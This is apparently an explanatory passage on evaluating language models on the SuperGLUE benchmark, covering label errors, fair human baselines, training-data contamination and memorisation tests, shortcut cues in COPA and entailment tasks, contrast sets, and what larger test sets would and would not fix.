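BoolQ probably has more wrong labels. Its creators checked 110 examples and agreed with 90% of the answers, about the same as the 89% that crowdworkers scored. Much of the apparent human error on BoolQ may therefore be label error, and a system that scores 92% may have partly learned how its annotators tended to answer.

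### Running a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, people and systems should answer the same test examples, and enough of them. At about 90% accuracy, a margin of error of 2 points takes roughly 860 examples. BoolQ, RTE, WiC, MultiRC and ReCoRD have that many. CB, COPA and WSC have fewer, so people would have to answer the whole test set, and the margin would still be wider than 2 points.

This need not be expensive. Five judgements on each of 860 examples make 4,300 judgements. At a minute each and $23.75 an hour, they would cost about $1,700 per task. Tasks with long passages, such as MultiRC, would cost more.

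Reviewers should check the labels before anyone sees the results, without knowing which answers came from people and which from systems. If they checked only the examples that people got wrong, their corrections would favour people. They should fix or remove bad labels and mark examples on which careful readers disagree, so that the organisers can report scores with and without those examples.

Declerck and colleagues recommend training people thoroughly and paying them well, to match some of the effort that goes into improving a system. It also helps to decide in advance what the human baseline will be. A typical person's score, the majority vote of five people and an expert's score are all useful, but they measure different things. A majority vote is a natural comparison for an ensemble of models, and an individual's score for a single model.

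Comparing people with a system example by example requires the organisers' help, because they hold the test labels. Nangia and Bowman sent their workers' answers privately to the GLUE team for scoring, and BERT's developers agreed to let the team score BERT on a chosen subset. With both sets of answers, the organisers could run McNemar's test on the examples where people and a system differ.

Declerck and colleagues also ask for each annotator's individual answers, the instructions, the pay and the annotators' backgrounds. Other researchers could use the individual answers to recalculate the human score under a different voting rule, which could change the WiC score by several points.

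## Checking what a right answer shows

A wrong label can cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong. A model can also gain points it didn't earn if the test question was in its training text, or if it learned a surface cue that happens to go with the right answer. The score doesn't show whether either happened, so researchers have to check for both separately. Even without these problems, the score measures only performance on the eight tasks.

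### Searching the training text

Contamination, the presence of test examples in a model's training data, is mostly accidental. Developers pretrain models on huge collections of web pages, some of which contain copies of benchmarks.

Anyone who has the training text can search it for test examples. Searching for exact copies misses those with small changes. Searching for shared word sequences, such as any 13 words in a row that occur in both the example and the training text, catches many of these, but it can also flag an example just because its passage contains a famous quotation or a standard legal phrase.

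The contents of the matching page also matter. For the BoolQ question about whether anyone lives in Harrow Point Lighthouse, a page in the training text with only the passage gives the model background that the test would provide anyway. If the page also has the question, the model may recognise the wording but has no answer to copy. Only a page with the passage, the question and the answer "no" lets it answer purely from memory.

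SuperGLUE keeps its test labels private, but the test questions are public and can end up in training text like anything else on the web. Copies of the official test files should at least come without answers.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched four large collections of training text for examples from 82 test sets. The collections included C4, which Google used to train T5, and The Pile, which the Pythia models were trained on. The search counted an example as contaminated if all its input fields, such as both sentences of a WiC pair, appeared in the same document. It ignored labels, which can take many forms ("entailment" in one copy, "0" in another). The table shows the percentage of each test set that was contaminated.

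| Test set | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | under 0.1 |
| CB | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| COPA | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 100 |
| MultiRC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReCoRD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RTE | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67.5 |
| WiC | 64.4 | 49.4 | 18.6 | 60.2 |
| Original Winograd sentences | 29.3 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 58.2 |
| WNLI (from GLUE) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

The Winograd figures cover the 273 original sentences, a main source of SuperGLUE's WSC training and development examples. The search did not include SuperGLUE's WSC test examples, which come from fiction books. The closest guide is WNLI, whose 146 test examples come from the same source. The search found only three of them, all in RedPajama. A WSC development score is therefore much more exposed to contamination than a test score. The WNLI figure does not rule out that a model has read the novels, but the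 novels do not include the labels.

All 500 COPA test questions are in RedPajama, probably because someone put the whole file online. COPA's answers are public too. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports models' scores on the 500 test questions and sorts the questions by difficulty, which required the answers.

The WiC figures are high in all four collections, but they do not prove that all four contain copies of WiC. WiC's sentences come from dictionaries, so a single file with all of WordNet's example sentences would match every WiC pair taken from WordNet. Such a file would still be a problem if it listed the sentences by meaning, because SuperGLUE's rules forbid entrants to use that information.

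*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database of contamination reports. SuperGLUE is listed there as contaminated in C4, OSCAR, The Pile and a later version of RedPajama, and for the models GPT-3 and Google's FLAN. In the database, any overlap above zero counts as contamination. In RedPajama the overlap ranges from 0% for MultiRC to 100% for COPA, so a listing for the whole suite does little to show whether a particular score is affected.

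### Whether contamination raised the scores

GPT-3's developers tried to remove benchmark text from the training data before they trained the model. A bug left much of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. They then checked how much difference it made. They flagged every benchmark example that shared a sequence of words with the training text (usually 13 words, fewer for short examples) and compared GPT-3's scores on the flagged examples with its scores on the rest. These are the results for the SuperGLUE development sets:

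| Task | Examples | Flagged | Score on flagged examples | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 61% | 90.3 | 88.2 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 60% | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| MultiRC | 953 | 59% | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| WSC | 104 | 40% | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| WiC | 638 | 8% | 53.1 | 51.3 |
| RTE | 277 | 8% | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| CB | 56 | 7% | 100.0 | 78.8 |
| COPA | 100 | 3% | 100.0 | 92.8 |

GPT-3's developers concluded that either their method had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. The BoolQ results suggest that overestimation was a large part of the explanation. The method flagged 60% of BoolQ, while Elazar and colleagues, who required the question to match as well as the passage, found at most 3% of its test set in any collection. BoolQ's passages come from Wikipedia, which is in many models' pretraining data. GPT-3's developers also manually checked three other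 reading datasets with many flagged examples. Every match they inspected contained the source text but not the questions and answers.

If most flagged examples are harmless, they can hide the effect of the few that are not. The ReCoRD gap of 2.1 points is larger than its margin of about 1.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the flagged articles may be easier. The developers suspected that the flagged examples were easier on another benchmark, PIQA, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar gap.

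GPT-3's developers confirmed by hand that 132 of the 273 original Winograd sentences were in the training text, in a different format from the test. GPT-3 scored 90.2% on the flagged sentences and 86.2% on the rest. That gap is well within the margin of error of about 8 points, and on the WSC development set GPT-3 scored lower on the flagged sentences. There are too few sentences to show whether the overlap raised its scores. Elazar and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found inflated Winograd results where the sentences overlapped heavily with the training text.

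Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared several ways of flagging contaminated examples by measuring how each affected scores. They estimated the gain from contamination as a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the unflagged examples. They tested seven Llama 1 and Pythia models, with up to 65 billion parameters, on 13 benchmarks, of which COPA was the only SuperGLUE task. They searched for each question together with its correct answer, so their matches are better evidence of contamination than matches on the question alone.

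Their methods flagged up to about half of COPA, but none showed a significant gain on it for any model. The gains on other benchmarks were large. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

Contamination therefore probably did not help these models much on COPA, though a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. If 250 questions are unflagged and the model gets 80% of them right, the standard error on that part is about 2.5 points, so an estimated gain of less than 5 points would not be significant. With half the questions flagged, a 5-point gain means that the model did 10 points better on the flagged questions than on the unflagged ones. Singh and colleagues saw a slight upward trend for COPA that they could not distinguish from chance. They found that larger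 models tended to benefit more from contamination where there was still room to improve, so the result may not hold for later models.

They argue that many developers underestimate the effect of contamination because their searches miss affected examples. In their tests, searching for sequences longer than eight tokens missed examples that had raised scores, and a single occurrence in the training text could be enough to affect scores. They got the best results overall by measuring only the longest unbroken match between an example and the training text, instead of adding up many short ones.

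### Getting a model to recite the test

A search needs access to the training text, which most developers do not release. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a test that needs only the model. It works on base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. The researchers give the model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it has answered. If it writes other test questions word for word, they were almost certainly in its training text.

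They count a match at three levels: the question alone, the question with its answer options, and both with the correct answer. For ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, they found matches for 89.0% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The rate was 85.6% with the options and 85.4% with the correct answer as well, so when this model had memorised a question and its options, it had nearly always memorised the answer too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited none of the OpenBookQA questions, though this does not prove that they were absent from its training data.

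None of the paper's 20 benchmarks is a SuperGLUE task, so it does not show whether current models have memorised SuperGLUE. Its method could be used to find out, and the development sets, whose labels are public, would be a natural place to start. WSC would need special care because many of the original Winograd sentences come in near-identical pairs, and a model shown one sentence can write the other. WinoGrande, a larger set of Winograd-style sentences, also has pairs, which differ by one word. For this reason, the researchers do not treat their WinoGrande results as evidence of leakage, although all four models in the paper appeared to leak between 12.6% and 14.4% of the test.

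The paper also proposes an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked example as wrong. It lowers ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four models. The correction is harsh. On OpenBookQA, for example, ERNIE's score falls from 98.6 to 14.2, although it got about 97% of the unleaked questions right, because those were only 14.6% of the total. ERNIE may be good at these questions, or it may have memorised the unleaked ones without reciting them. Finding out which would require newly written questions.

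### COPA without the premise

A shortcut is a surface cue that lets a model find the right answer without the skill the task is meant to test. Researchers often look for shortcuts by removing the part of the input that a reader needs to answer. If a model still does better than chance, the rest of the input must contain a clue.

In a COPA question, that part is the premise. "Someone forgot the toast under the grill" and "Someone washed the dishes" are both ordinary events, and nobody can choose between them without knowing that the kitchen filled with smoke. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* is named after a horse that seemed to solve simple problems but was reacting to its handler's involuntary cues. The paper reports that RoBERTa, trained on the answer options alone, got 59.6% of the test questions right. Guessing would get 50% on average, with a margin of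 about 4 points on 500 questions.

They traced this to common words. In 106 of the 500 training questions, only one of the two options contained "a", and that option was correct 57.5% of the time. When only one option contained "the", it was correct 38.8% of the time, so a model would do better by choosing the other option. A single word is weak evidence, since 106 coin tosses would quite often split as unevenly as the results for "a". The 59.6% is much stronger evidence, because the cues the model learned from the training questions also worked on the test questions.

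The researchers ran the options-only model three times and called a test question easy if the model got it right every time. That gave 190 easy questions and 310 hard ones. BERT, fine-tuned as usual with the premise included, scored 83.9% on the easy questions and 71.9% on the hard ones. But some easy questions may be easy for other reasons. An older system that counted how often words occur together, and never trained on COPA, also scored about 6 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones.

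To remove the cues, the team asked five fluent English speakers to write a new premise for each training question, so that the wrong option became the right one. In one original question, a woman hums to herself, and the correct cause is that she is in a good mood, while the wrong option is that she is nervous. In the mirrored version she trembles, and the correct cause is that she is nervous. Every option is now correct once and wrong once, so a model can't tell from an option's words alone whether it is correct. Crowdworkers correctly answered 97% of a sample of the balanced questions and 100% of a sample of the original ones.

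The team then trained BERT and RoBERTa on the balanced set of 1,000 questions, and also on half of it to match the size of the original set. All scores below are for the original test questions.

| Model | Training set | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT | Balanced, half | 74.3 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| BERT | Balanced, full | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
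| RoBERTa | Original | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced, half | 86.1 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced, full | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

When BERT is trained on the full balanced set, its gap between easy and hard questions disappears, and its overall score falls by only 2 points. The researchers conclude that BERT uses the cues when they are there but can learn the task to some degree without them. The half-size results support the conclusion that BERT uses the cues, since the gap shrinks from 12 points to 4 with the same amount of training data. RoBERTa's gain on the hard questions seems to come from having more data, because it scores 85.4% with the half-size set, almost the same as before.

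The researchers also say that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on the cues, but a later result makes that less certain. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) found that RoBERTa got 78% of COPA questions right even when the words in each answer option were in random order, and takes this as evidence of shortcuts that link the question to the right option. But shuffled words keep much of their meaning. A person who read "grill toast the under forgot someone" would still connect it with a smoky kitchen. This result shows that RoBERTa hardly needs grammar to do fairly well on COPA, and that associations between words may be enough for many of the questions.

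### Entailment and shared words

Researchers can run the same kind of test on entailment by hiding the text and showing the model only the statement. In SNLI, a large entailment dataset, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples, as Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A system that sees only the statement "The man is sleeping" can therefore guess that the text doesn't entail it. Several earlier studies found that simple classifiers did well on SNLI and MultiNLI when given only part of the input.

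That does not prove that RTE and CB have the same weakness. Jiang and de Marneffe found no such clues in CB's statements. But BERT++ was trained on MultiNLI first, so it could have carried over shortcuts learned from that dataset's clues. For RTE, a team can train a model on the statements alone and compare its development score with 52.7%, the score from always giving the more common answer. A score well above that would point to a shortcut.

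Hiding the text does not reveal shortcuts that use both parts of the input. A model may have learned that a statement follows if it repeats the words of the text. HANS, a test set for entailment models, checks for three versions of this habit:

| Cue | Text | Statement that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The same words in another order | The nurse thanked the driver. | The driver thanked the nurse. |
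| An unbroken run of words from the text | The guide near the tourists slept. | The tourists slept. |
| A complete clause from the text | If the train stopped, the lights went out. | The train stopped. |

A model that relies on shared words will answer "entailment" to all three. It could still do well on an ordinary test set if most of the statements that reuse the text's words also follow from the text.

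### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues proposed a more general check. Experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer. Each original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Because the edits are small, any misleading cue in the original stays in place, and a model that relies on it will give the old answer.

In the BoolQ example, the passage says that Harrow Point Lighthouse has stood empty since its keepers left in 1971. An editor could change this to "has had a single keeper since the others left in 1971". The question stays the same, but the answer changes from no to yes. A model that had learned to associate "left in 1971" with "no" would get the edited version wrong.

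The method also suits tasks like MultiRC, in which a model judges possible answers one at a time. MC-TACO, one of the datasets the team edited, has a passage that describes a man called Tom as "a dissolute alcoholic". The question is how often Tom drinks, and "Every other night" is a likely answer. In the edited passage, Tom has very healthy habits, so the same answer becomes unlikely.

Models did worse on contrast sets built for ten datasets than on the original test sets, by up to 25%. One person could produce around 1,000 edited examples in about a week, though the effort varied a lot between datasets. The editors did not select changes that fooled a particular model, because the test would then mostly reflect that model's weaknesses.

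The team also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right. A system that always answers yes gets most BoolQ questions right, but it would fail every contrast set that includes both a yes and a no. Consistency is a strict measure, like exact match on MultiRC. A model that gets 90% of examples right and makes mistakes at random would get only 73% of three-example sets entirely right, so readers should compare a model's consistency with what random mistakes would produce at the same accuracy.

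Contrast sets can show that a model relies on a shortcut, but a good result does not prove that it uses none, because nobody can write every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend building contrast sets before a dataset's release, which is no longer possible for SuperGLUE's tasks. Researchers who build them later may already know how existing models fail and write edits around those failures.

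Bowman and Dahl regard contrast sets as a promising way to repair datasets with known flaws. They are more doubtful about having experts write whole benchmarks, because experts tend to test the phenomena they already study. They also oppose building test sets only from examples that current models get wrong, since a new model could then look better just by making different mistakes. The contrast-set team avoids this last problem by keeping models out of the process, but the problem of experts favoring what they study remains.

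Recent models still do worse when tasks are slightly edited, at least in programming. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats a 2026 experiment called MaxxBench, which changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks and updated the automatic checks to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the edited ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks. The edited tasks may also be harder than the originals, and programming is very different from reading a paragraph. The result is a reason to test current models on edited SuperGLUE questions, but it does not predict how they would do.

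### What the eight tasks leave out

Even a model with no shortcuts and clean training data would only have shown what SuperGLUE tests. The criteria that Wang and colleagues used to choose the tasks were sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude a lot:

- **Writing.** On most tasks a model only has to choose a label or an option, so a SuperGLUE score is no evidence that it can write a clear letter or summarise a report.
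- **Long texts and long tasks.** A COPA premise with one of its options fits into 32 tokens, and even ReCoRD uses only part of a news article. Each question needs one answer, so the model never has to plan several steps or notice and correct its own mistakes. The programming tasks in MaxxBench ask for much more of this.
- **Other languages.** Every text is in English. Researchers have built versions of some tasks in other languages, such as XL-WiC, but those results do not enter the score.
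- **Expert knowledge.** People had to be able to do every task without specialist training. Newer tests fill this gap with graduate-level science questions and difficult mathematics.

The tasks are also narrower than their names suggest. Bowman and Dahl distinguish an ability from the dataset used to measure it. BoolQ, for example, tests reading with questions that people typed into Google and that Wikipedia could answer. People tend to type questions they expect a search engine to handle, so BoolQ may leave out questions they would ask only a teacher or a friend.

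Fixed answer choices also limit what a right answer shows. Every BoolQ answer is yes or no, so a model never has to recognise that a passage doesn't answer the question. Only CB has a separate "neutral" label for such cases, and it is rare.

### What larger test sets would fix

In 2021, Bowman and Dahl set out four criteria for a good language-understanding benchmark and said they knew of no benchmark for a broad, difficult task that met them all. The table applies the criteria to SuperGLUE.

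| Criterion | SuperGLUE's main faults | Would more examples of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| A good score should mean that the model has the ability | Giveaway words, contamination, narrow sources | No |
| Labels should be correct and unambiguous | Wrong labels, and single answers where readers disagree | No |
| The test should be able to detect real differences | Very small test sets for WSC and CB | Yes |
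| The benchmark should reveal harmful social bias and not reward it | One small gender test, which does not count toward the score | No |

More examples would clearly fix only the third fault. With about 1,800 test examples each, WSC and CB would have a margin of error of one point at 95% accuracy. Collecting that many is affordable for two tasks, but costs rise quickly as models improve and the differences between them shrink. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million, even at $15 an hour and with optimistic assumptions about annotators' speed.

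A larger test set would not remove shortcuts. If COPA's creators had written 5,000 test questions in the same way, the options-only model would probably still score about 60%, and the larger set would only make that estimate more precise. Removing the shortcut takes different questions, such as the mirrored ones. Newly written questions would also solve contamination until copies reached the web and then the next model's training text, but broader coverage would require new tasks.

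Adding examples would not correct wrong labels, because careless annotation would mislabel the new ones at the same rate. The remedy is to have several people check each example. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found about 20% of examples in several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous. Organisers could drop such examples, accept more than one answer, or ask the model to predict how people's answers would divide.

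Social bias needs separate tests, because a model can sometimes raise its main score by relying on a stereotype that is common in the test texts. SuperGLUE includes AX-g for this purpose, and entrants must submit answers to it before they can see their test scores. Bowman and Dahl found that most papers that reported SuperGLUE test scores left out the AX-g result. One option they suggest is for a benchmark's website to show only a figure combining the two scores, so that teams could not publish the main score without the bias result.
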